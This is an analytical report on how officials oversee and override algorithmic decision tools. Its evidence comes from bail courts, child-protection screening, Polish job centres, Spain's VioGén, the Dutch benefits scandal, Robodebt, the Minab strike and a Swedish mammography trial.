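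Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact syntax to matter less in programming, and they left it out of their quiz. They consider debugging, reading code and understanding its basic concepts essential for checking what an AI has written. They reached this view by reasoning and did not measure whether people with higher quiz scores caught more of an AI's errors. Balepur and colleagues' results support the view indirectly, because students with more background knowledge understood the agent's code better.

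Supervisors also need some skills that their original job may never have taught them, such as working out what information an AI is likely to have and questioning it when an answer seems odd. These skills cannot replace knowledge of the work. A supervisor who questions an AI well about a loan still has to recognise a bad answer, and a bank that hires fewer junior loan officers will eventually have fewer people who can recognise one.

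## Records of deployed systems: when officials override, and with what result

A supervisor who recognises a bad answer still has to reject it. Records from courts, a child-protection hotline, job centres and police stations show how often officials overrode a computer's recommendation in real cases, and some also show what happened next. Most of the informative records date from before 2020, because outcomes take years to appear and few agencies share their files. The tools were simple by today's standards, mostly questionnaires and statistical scores, so the records are weak evidence about how officials respond to fluent advice from a language model.

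### How to read an override rate

Two officials with the same override rate can leave very different numbers of errors. Suppose each reviews the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and overrides 50, a rate of 5 per cent. One overrides 40 wrong recommendations and 10 correct ones, which leaves 20 errors. The other chooses at random and will typically override two or three wrong ones and 47 or 48 correct ones, which leaves about 95 errors.

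A high override rate is as ambiguous as a low one, because it can come from vigilance or prejudice. To interpret either, a supervisor needs to know how the overridden cases turned out. The time spent on each case and the recorded reasons also help, although people can write an acceptable reason for a decision they made on other grounds. The supervisor should also sort overrides by direction and by group, because an office with a modest overall rate may direct nearly all its harsh overrides at one group of applicants.

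Some overrides have nothing to do with accuracy. A judge may accept that a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of missing court but think people should go free at that level of risk. Counting this override as either a caught error or a mistake would confuse the judge's values with the judge's skill.

### Judges and risk scores

American courts have allowed risk scores partly because judges can override them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green describes rulings by the supreme courts of Indiana (2010) and Wisconsin (2016) that accepted such scores in sentencing as long as judges kept discretion over how to use them. The rulings rely on judges as a safeguard but don't show that judges perform this role well.

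The best test of that comes from bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. A tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall. They still overrode more recommendations to release than to detain, because the tool recommended release about five times as often.

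The researchers could not directly observe whether the overrides helped, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They relied on the court's shift system, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everybody at some levels of risk, and their records suggest how such defendants behave when all of them go free. The researchers then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. A judge who differed from the tool only in wanting to release more people would match its results, while one who was better at picking whom to release would do better.

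Nine judges in ten did worse than the tool, and the rest did better. On average, the choices of the judges who did worse added 2.4 percentage points to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges did no better than if they had overridden the tool at random.

A manager with only the override log could not have told the better judges from the weaker ones. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar experience, demographics and politics, although far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. The groups differed in their use of information that the tool ignored, such as details of the charge, signs of mental illness or the notes of the officer who prepared the report. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state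 address, which predicts little. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money.

The estimated share of judges who did worse than the tool depends on the extrapolation from lenient judges. If the researchers had assumed only the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, the share could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. Several other ways of extrapolating gave similar results, which makes the finding more credible. The description of the good judges is less certain because it is based on about six people, a tenth of the 62 judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this part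 of the evidence suggestive. The judges usually decided from the paperwork, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so judges who question defendants properly might do better. The city temporarily stopped using the tool in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding from hiring. In a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm ended up with worse employees.

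Judges also respond to the risk of blame. In Kentucky, judges received algorithmic recommendations in some bail cases but not in others, which allowed the economist Alex Albright to isolate their effect. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even where the predicted risk had not, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright argues that a judge who follows a recommendation is less exposed if the defendant commits another crime. Elections seem to push judges the other way, towards detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct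 by defendants barely changed. Fear of voters, rather than greater deference to the tool, probably explains the temporary increase.

Kentucky also shows why supervisors need to compare overrides across groups. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges there overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool was intended as a bail reform, but it widened the racial gap in releases without increasing releases overall. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more. A supervisor would have to separate these two causes, since persuading individual judges to treat defendants alike would not remove a difference between counties.

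*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a trial in which a similar tool's recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions when the two differed, so judges do not err towards harshness everywhere.

### Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

The most encouraging record comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which combines hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that a child will be removed from home or that somebody will call about the child again. If the score for risk of removal is 18 or higher, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against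 an investigation.

For some time, a fault in the tool's database queries returned zeros for facts that were on file, so some families got the wrong score, though most scores were right or nearly right. No ethics board would let researchers plant such errors in real child-protection cases, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the accident as an experiment, comparing the score that workers saw with the one they should have seen. Its data covers 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

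The workers did use the tool. They sent about 45 per cent of calls for investigation both before and after it was introduced, but the calls they chose afterwards matched its scores more closely. Among families who should have had the mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Workers also resisted many of the tool's mistakes, particularly scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation when the true score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30 per cent otherwise. Families who should have been flagged were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

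Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They overrode 34 per cent of all mandatory flags and 43 per cent of those the fault had produced, so they still investigated 57 per cent of the wrongly flagged families. Lower down the scale, scores that were too high made little visible difference to their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland sentencing that found the reverse. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but followed mistakenly light ones for violent offences. Officials may notice the errors they most fear making. If so, a supervisor should check more closely for the other kind.

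The workers could hear from the caller what had happened and how recently, which the tool could not. They could also open the county's records, which still had the correct values for the facts that the tool had read as zeros. All of them had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later, who had always had a score to look at, would do as well.

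The score came without an explanation, which may have helped by forcing workers to look at the records. A list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, or it might have led workers to think they didn't need to check the records. The workers seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the tool was broken. Their corrections limited the damage, but somebody had to compare the tool's inputs with the records to find the cause.

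A decision that matches the correct score may still be wrong, because the correct score is only another prediction. The investigations offer a partial check. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and for 15 per cent of the rest. But opening a case was also a human decision, and nobody visited the families whose calls the workers had screened out.

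A second group of researchers asked whether the workers made the tool's decisions fairer. Cheng and colleagues concluded that they did. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with updated data from the county and again found that the tool alone would have produced a larger racial gap in investigations than the workers did. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead compared the workers' decisions before and after the tool arrived, and found only slight changes by race. Both findings can be true if the workers cancelled out a disparity that the tool would otherwise have added.

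A smaller gap in investigation rates does not prove that decisions improved. If poor families have longer files because they use more public services, the tool may overstate their risk, and the workers were right to discount it. But if some of the children whose calls they screened out were in danger, the overrides that narrowed the gap left those children at risk. To settle this, the county would need to know what happened to the children it did not investigate. The records that De-Arteaga and colleagues used end in December 2017, when the tool was 16 months old, so they do not cover how workers used later versions.

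### Officials who almost never override

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a 24-item questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in the third profile, about one in three of the unemployed, had access to almost no help. Counsellors could change the profile that the software assigned, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that early on they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Almost half of the counsellors had used the option at least once, but at that rate a counsellor who profiled 234 people, the average caseload in 2014, would have made only one or two changes.

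Such a low override rate is good news only if the profiles were accurate. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes, however, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

The working conditions explain the rate better. In 2015, 69 per cent of the interviews took four minutes or less, which leaves about 15 seconds for each of the 16 required questions. Counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw a warning that the system recorded every change, while accepting the profile required no explanation. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared trouble from their superiors if somebody later questioned an override. The unemployed person could not appeal, so a counsellor who accepted a wrong profile was unlikely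 to face consequences.

Counsellors did use their own judgement, but the log did not capture it. The list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless clients, or a lack of job-seeking skills if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the scoring produced. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) concludes that such workarounds existed alongside a reluctance to override. An auditor who saw only the 0.58 per cent would have thought that the software decided nearly everything, when counsellors were partly deciding its output. In one respect these workarounds are worse than open overrides, because they corrupt the data needed to evaluate or improve the system.

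After Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the legal basis for the data was inadequate, the government abolished the profiling.

Police in Spain have used VioGén, a tool for assessing domestic violence cases, since 2007. It turns the answers to 35 questions about an attack and the attacker into a risk level, which determines how much protection a woman gets. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) quotes officials as saying that police accept the result about 95 per cent of the time. Both AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* attribute that figure to a 2014 study, so it may be a poor guide to what police do today.

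The newspaper also found that 55 of 98 women killed after an assessment had been rated at negligible or low risk. That count makes the ratings look worse than they are, because 83 per cent of active cases have those ratings. If that share was similar in earlier years, women with higher ratings were nearly four times as likely to be killed, even though they received more protection. The ratings are therefore informative, but a low rating does not guarantee safety, since 14 per cent of women rated at low risk later reported further harm. An officer with strong evidence of danger should therefore be willing to raise the rating.

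Officers often lack the time to gather such evidence. In some places one officer looks after more than 100 women, according to a police union. Lobna Hemid, whom her husband killed in 2022, was tired during her interview and wanted to go home to her children. Neighbours who had heard her screams told reporters that the police never interviewed them. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the officers accepted the rating. Nobody can know whether a longer inquiry would have changed the rating, but an officer who has only the questionnaire answers has little basis for disagreeing with it.

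Overriding can also make things worse. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a 2020 judgment against Spain's interior ministry in a case where the VioGén tool had rated a woman's risk as low, and officers reduced it to the lowest level without further inquiry. The New York Times reports what appears to be the same case, but attributes the lowest rating to VioGén. If it is the same case, the newspaper blamed the tool for the officers' override. An agency can avoid this confusion by storing the tool's rating and the final rating separately.

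The judge in the newspaper's account might have been a second check on the VioGén score, but refused the woman a restraining order and cited the score among the reasons. Other judges are more independent of the tool. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga, told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women with low ratings and sometimes sees no danger where the rating is high.

Spain has since revised the tool. *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025) introduced VioGén-2 from June 2025. *Datos estadísticos* (2026), which gives the system's figures for May 2026, lists four risk levels and no longer includes "negligible". Police had made more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025. If they changed 5 per cent of them, that would be more than 350,000 overrides to learn from. Yet Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there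 are no good answers about how police use the tool in their decisions.

### Information, time, authority and consequences

The override rates in the table are not directly comparable, because the Allegheny figure covers only the highest-risk flags.

| | Bail judges | Allegheny hotline | Polish job centres | Spanish police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 18% | 34% of mandatory flags | 0.58% | About 5%, from a 2014 study |
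| Information beyond the score | Charges, circumstances, officers' notes | The call and the original records | The interview | The interview, plus any further inquiries |
| Time | Usually decided before a hearing of under five minutes | Apparently enough to check records | Mostly four minutes or less | Often short |
| Authority | Full | Supervisor's approval needed to reject a flag | Full on paper, but some managers discouraged it | Could change the rating |
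| Consequences of overriding | Blame if a released defendant reoffends | An extra approval | A written reason, a logged change and fear of reprisal | Little evidence |
| Known results | Most judges did worse than the tool | Workers corrected many wrong scores | Unknown | Unknown, with one harmful case |

The judges and the Allegheny hotline workers both had extra information, but their tasks differed. The hotline workers had to notice that a score did not fit a family, and they could look up the correct facts in a few clicks. The judges had the much harder task of predicting people's behaviour better than a tool that was working properly. Someone may therefore be good at catching a malfunction but bad at improving on a sound prediction. A supervisor can reasonably encourage staff to override the tool when they can point to a wrong or missing fact, and ask for stronger evidence when they only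 have a different impression of the person.

Officials in all four places could depart from the tool, so formal authority explains little of the difference in how often they did. Paperwork alone doesn't explain much either, because the Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval and still rejected a third of the flags. Polish counsellors faced paperwork too, but they also had very short interviews and feared reprisal. There are only four cases, and they also differ in country, task and tool, so they can't show how much each factor mattered.

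An employer can at least avoid making it easier to agree with the computer than to disagree. In Poland, only the counsellors who disagreed had to explain themselves. A fairer rule would require officials to give a short reason in a random sample of all cases, including those where they agreed, and someone would then check how both kinds of case turned out.

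## Official inquiries into supervision that failed

Official inquiries are better than override logs for finding out why nobody changed the rule behind a harmful decision. The logs seldom record the reason, but investigators can demand internal memos, question ministers under oath and establish who knew what and when.

Governments hold inquiries only after something has gone badly wrong, not when a caseworker catches a faulty score in time, so inquiries can't show how often supervision succeeds. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they did at the time. Investigators read the memo that proved right but rarely count the other memos from that year that predicted problems and were wrong. They can learn a good deal about why supervisors missed a problem, but almost nothing about how many false alarms those supervisors had to deal with.

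### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance that covers up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for those on low incomes. The benefits office, part of the tax authority, pays it in advance and later reclaims any overpayment. In 2013 the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected other benefits using fake addresses, and ministers demanded tougher action against fraud. The office then treated many parents as fraudsters, mostly wrongly, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives.

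From 2013 the office used a risk-classification model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the model. The office trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and scored it from 0 to 1. Each month, case workers received the 100 applications with the highest scores.

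The case workers could read the application, phone the parent or ask for documents, and then release the payment or change it. They couldn't see which indicators had produced the score, so they had a signal that something was probably wrong with the application but didn't know what.

A reviewer in that position will tend to look for any error, and there was usually one to find because the allowance had many conditions. According to a government project proposal from the time, most childminder agencies had inaccurate contracts or timesheets. If most files contain an error, a reviewer who searches hard enough will find one in most of the files the model picks, even if it picks them at random. The number of errors that case workers found was therefore poor evidence that the model worked.

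One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The data protection authority could confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority says its use began in 2013. Being a foreigner raised the score, but not enough by itself to make it high. Foreigners must live in the country lawfully to be entitled, but a foreigner with a valid residence permit can be just as entitled as a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority found the indicator discriminatory, partly because the office could have used lawful residence instead.

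A comparison of selection rates by nationality might have revealed this. The office eventually dropped the indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors when staff retrained the model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the model as a case of discrimination, and Amnesty International argues elsewhere that the model's self-learning created a loop in which the model flagged foreigners more and more. The retraining result is some evidence against that, since a strong loop should have kept the indicator useful. Even without a loop, the indicator had disadvantaged foreigners for at least two and a half years.

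Outside supervisors had trouble too, because they depended on the office's answers. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete. The tax authority later received a €2.7 million fine. *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (Dutch News, 2021) links the fine to the authority's records of second nationalities. The model did not use those records and counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch.

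The model cannot have caused most of the harm. It selected a hundred files a month, or 1,200 a year, while 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by June 2021. That total is probably too high. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 people who received compensation were not really victims. But even half of 42,000 is far more than the model could have selected in the time.

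Many of the others had used a childcare organisation that the tax authority suspected of fraud. The office stopped the allowances of all the organisation's customers at once, sometimes without warning, before anyone had investigated the individual parents. Officials called this the "80/20" approach because they assumed, without data, that 80 per cent of such parents had done something wrong and 20 per cent had not. The National Ombudsman investigated one case in which the office treated 232 families this way. Investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the organisation, and even on the officials' own assumption, about 46 of the families were innocent.

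The next step followed a rule that no case worker could soften. If a parent had missed a signature or part of their own contribution, the office reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. If it also decided that the parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, it refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 equal instalments, or €1,250 a month on a debt of €30,000. Amnesty International reports that the office applied that judgment automatically to parents who owed more than €3,000 and whom it had marked as fraudsters. A reviewer who correctly found that a signature was missing could therefore still trigger a ruinous decision. Better review of individual cases would have spared some families, but the penalty would still have been far out of proportion to the error.

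The office was also under pressure to recover money. It had received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits, and its directors ran it to meet that condition until 2019. Stopping an allowance by mistake saved as much money as stopping one correctly, until the parent won an appeal. Parents seldom won, because the office handled objections slowly and did not ensure that they went to someone other than the official who had made the original decision.

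Several people did object, and the parliamentary committee was able to trace how far their warnings travelled.

| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The state's lawyer advised that the office could reduce an allowance instead of cancelling it, and should judge each case on its merits | The office chose the strict option, which the lawyer had called "arguable" |
| Late 2014 | Tax officials told Eric Wiebes, the junior finance minister, that the rule could cause parents serious financial problems | Officials at the social affairs ministry opposed a change, and Wiebes did not pursue it |
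| 2015 | Senior tax officials noted that politicians should discuss the effect of the group approach on innocent parents | The item stayed on an action list for a long time and then vanished |
| March 2017 | A technical coordinator described the office's errors in a memo to its managers and argued for compensation | Nobody told Wiebes |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman published a critical report on the 232 families | The next junior minister regarded the case as isolated until 2019 |

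The people who understood the harm mostly had no power to change the rule. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they had epistemic access but lacked causal power. The ministers had that power but said they had not understood the harm. Their account deserves some suspicion, since they had an interest in giving it. The committee found that two of them had received signs that the repayments were out of proportion, and one had letters from the parents.

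The courts could have stopped the rule much earlier, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it for years, and officials took this as confirmation that they had no choice. The court reversed its position in October 2019, and the government introduced proportionate repayments that December. By then the Ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament and the parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, had spent years pressing the issue. In the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English*, the journalist Jan Kleinnijenhuis says it all started with González Pérez.

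The committee had less than six months, and its remit excluded the role of junior staff and the use of nationality in risk profiles. Its report therefore gives strong evidence about ministers and senior officials, but little about what case workers thought when they opened a flagged file or how often they quietly let a family off.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, also harmed people who claimed benefits. It tried to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It used income averaging, a simple rule rather than machine learning, so nobody could blame the harm on a model too complex to understand. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported while on benefits.

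Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no earnings for the 13 fortnights they spent on benefits. Averaging their yearly income of A$13,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight, so they appear to have left A$6,500 unreported while on benefits. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people claim benefits because their earnings are not steady. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

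Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches by hand and could ask an employer for the real figures. The new scheme removed most of that work, so the department in effect stopped investigating before it acted. People on benefits had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes by finding payslips several years old, and the scheme used the average if they could not.

The scheme then grew far beyond what staff could have checked by hand. The Australian Government's response to the Commission lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the two later versions of the scheme. About four-fifths of the reviews took place after the government had ample time to discover that the method was wrong.

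Officials had raised doubts before robodebt started. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes an assistant director at the Department of Human Services who objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy or legal experts. Their superior agreed but felt there was too little time to hold it back. Other staff told the Commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some left the public service.

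The legal warnings were even more direct. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that a second department, Social Services, received advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Commission found no evidence that anyone at the time passed this advice to Human Services, which was developing the scheme. In January 2015 Human Services itself told its minister that the law might need to change. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports from the hearings that a senior lawyer at Human Services raised concerns again in 2017, but nobody acted on them.

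Tribunals also repeatedly rejected income averaging on appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme still ran until 2019. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department went on averaging everyone else's income. A supervisor who reviewed the appeals together would have seen the same fault in all of them.

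The Commission largely attributes the failure to what officials gained or risked. The preface to its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality" and how far public servants went to please ministers who wanted savings. It also describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis. The EDPS noted that staff worked to targets that rewarded the number of debt notices.

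Outside pressure ended the scheme. The Federal Court found it unlawful, and in 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The government has since accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

Robodebt shows that supervisors can understand a system's flaw and still lack the power to stop it. Any Australian official could have explained averaging in a sentence and found its flaw with simple arithmetic, and several did. Explanations and AI training would have added little there. Those officials needed the authority to stop the scheme, or a way to reach someone who had it and would listen. This is a reason to doubt that the Dutch problem would have been fixed just by telling case workers why the model had flagged a family, which they could not see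 for themselves.

### The Minab school strike

The evidence on the third case is much weaker. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was using Maven, a Palantir system that helps staff choose and plan targets.

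The Pentagon has investigated the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but had not published its findings by 26 November, Newsweek reported that month in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Members of Congress had demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), published by the partisan site Crust News, relayed a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been almost finished for months. Everything known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials and other press sources.

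These sources agree that the intelligence was out of date. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that a school had stood on the site for years, with its own walls and entrance, but reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that it was part of a military base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed the changes years earlier and written a note, but the people planning the strike missed it because the military's systems were not connected. ProPublica adds that the Pentagon had earlier cut the staff whose job was to reduce civilian harm.

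The sources disagree about AI's role in the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials cited by Bloomberg listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Semafor's sources blame people instead. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. These accounts are partly compatible, because software can work as designed on old data and people can rely on the result too readily. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, outsiders cannot tell how long the reviewers had, what they saw on their screens or whether any of them objected.

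### Elish's moral crumple zone

M. C. Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots reacted wrongly. The pilots received much of the blame, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

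Elish's idea does not fit the Dutch case workers well. The parliamentary committee directed its criticism at ministers, senior officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021. While the policy was running, parents took most of the blame. Some had believed childcare organisations that advertised free places, which the rules did not allow. Officials also tried to drive bad childminder agencies out of business by stopping the allowances of the parents who used them. These parents had very little control and took the blame for failures elsewhere, as Elish describes, but they were not operating or supervising anything, so the term fits them only loosely.

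Robodebt followed much the same course. People on benefits first had to prove that they had not cheated, and the Commission later held ministers and senior officials responsible. In its response, the government said that ministers of the former government bear "ultimate responsibility". The Commission's evidence on the ignored legal warnings supports that claim, though it was an easy one for the ministers' political opponents to make. In both countries, a long public inquiry helped shift the blame from people with little power to the powerful. Most faulty systems never get such an inquiry, so crumple zones may be more common than these two cases suggest.

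Minab could become the clearest of the three examples, or a counterexample. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If that person had only old images and a few minutes, punishing them alone would protect whoever failed to update the intelligence or connect the systems. But blaming the software can protect the same people. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* observes that AI is becoming a focus of blame even when there is no evidence that anyone used it. Before accepting either explanation, an investigator would need to know who could have updated the target's record and who decided how much time each target got.

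Supervisors of such systems have a practical reason to put warnings in writing, with the date and the recipient's name. The Dutch coordinator's memo and the Australian legal advice did not stop the harm at the time, but years later they helped investigators work out who had known about it and who had the power to end it.

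## Field trials of redesigned decision processes

The Dutch and Australian officials who spotted a harmful rule mostly lacked the power to change it. A supervisor who can redesign the decision process has that power. They can change which cases people see, in what order, with what information and with what authority, instead of correcting outputs one by one. This is a supervisor's widest power because one change affects every later case, including those nobody would have thought to check. Mistakes in a redesign also affect every later case, so a supervisor should test it before relying on it.

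Even a bank that cannot alter the model it bought can use most of the levers below.

| Lever | Example in a lending office | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Every application with a score between 40 and 60 goes to an officer | Officers get more files than they can read carefully |
| Sorting | Officers start with the refusals, where the model errs most | Files at the back of the queue get little attention |
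| Second readers | Two officers read every large application | The second officer copies the first |
| Blind first judgement | The officer records a decision before the score appears | Reviews take longer, and officers may still give up a right answer |
| Reason codes | Officers choose a reason from a short list | Staff pick the nearest code when none fits |
| Appeals | A different officer reviews the refusal if the applicant asks | Applicants without time or confidence don't ask |
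| Stopping rules | The bank suspends automatic refusals if they pass a set weekly rate | Nobody is free to process the files by hand |

Most of the experiments described earlier kept the process fixed and measured how well people coped with it. A field trial can compare two whole processes on real cases.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Each reads hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader.

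*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of the scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they turned on the AI's marks around suspicious areas only at the end of their reading. For the riskiest 1 per cent of scans, they had instructions to call the woman back for more tests unless the AI's finding was obviously false. The software failed for 342 women, whose scans went to standard double reading.

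*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
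| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 under the standard process.

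The gain came from using radiologists' attention differently. They still made every decision, so apart from the instruction about the riskiest 1 per cent, the AI could improve results only by changing how many of them read each scan and where they looked. About nine scans in ten had one reader instead of two. The riskiest tenth had two readers under either process, but with AI those readers knew the scans were risky and could check the marked areas.

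Sorting also makes cancer more common among the scans that get the most attention. Suppose 6 scans in 1,000 show cancer and the AI puts 5 of them in the top tenth. A radiologist reading that tenth would see one cancer in every 20 scans, instead of one in every 167. People are more likely to miss rare targets, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, a study of airport security. But the trial tested the sorting, the marks and the instruction to call women back together, so it can't show how many of the 76 extra cancers were found because of each.

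The interval-cancer result is reassuring but weaker than the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases" on Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* suggests. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers met their aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not more than 20 per cent worse, but they did not show that it reduced interval cancers.

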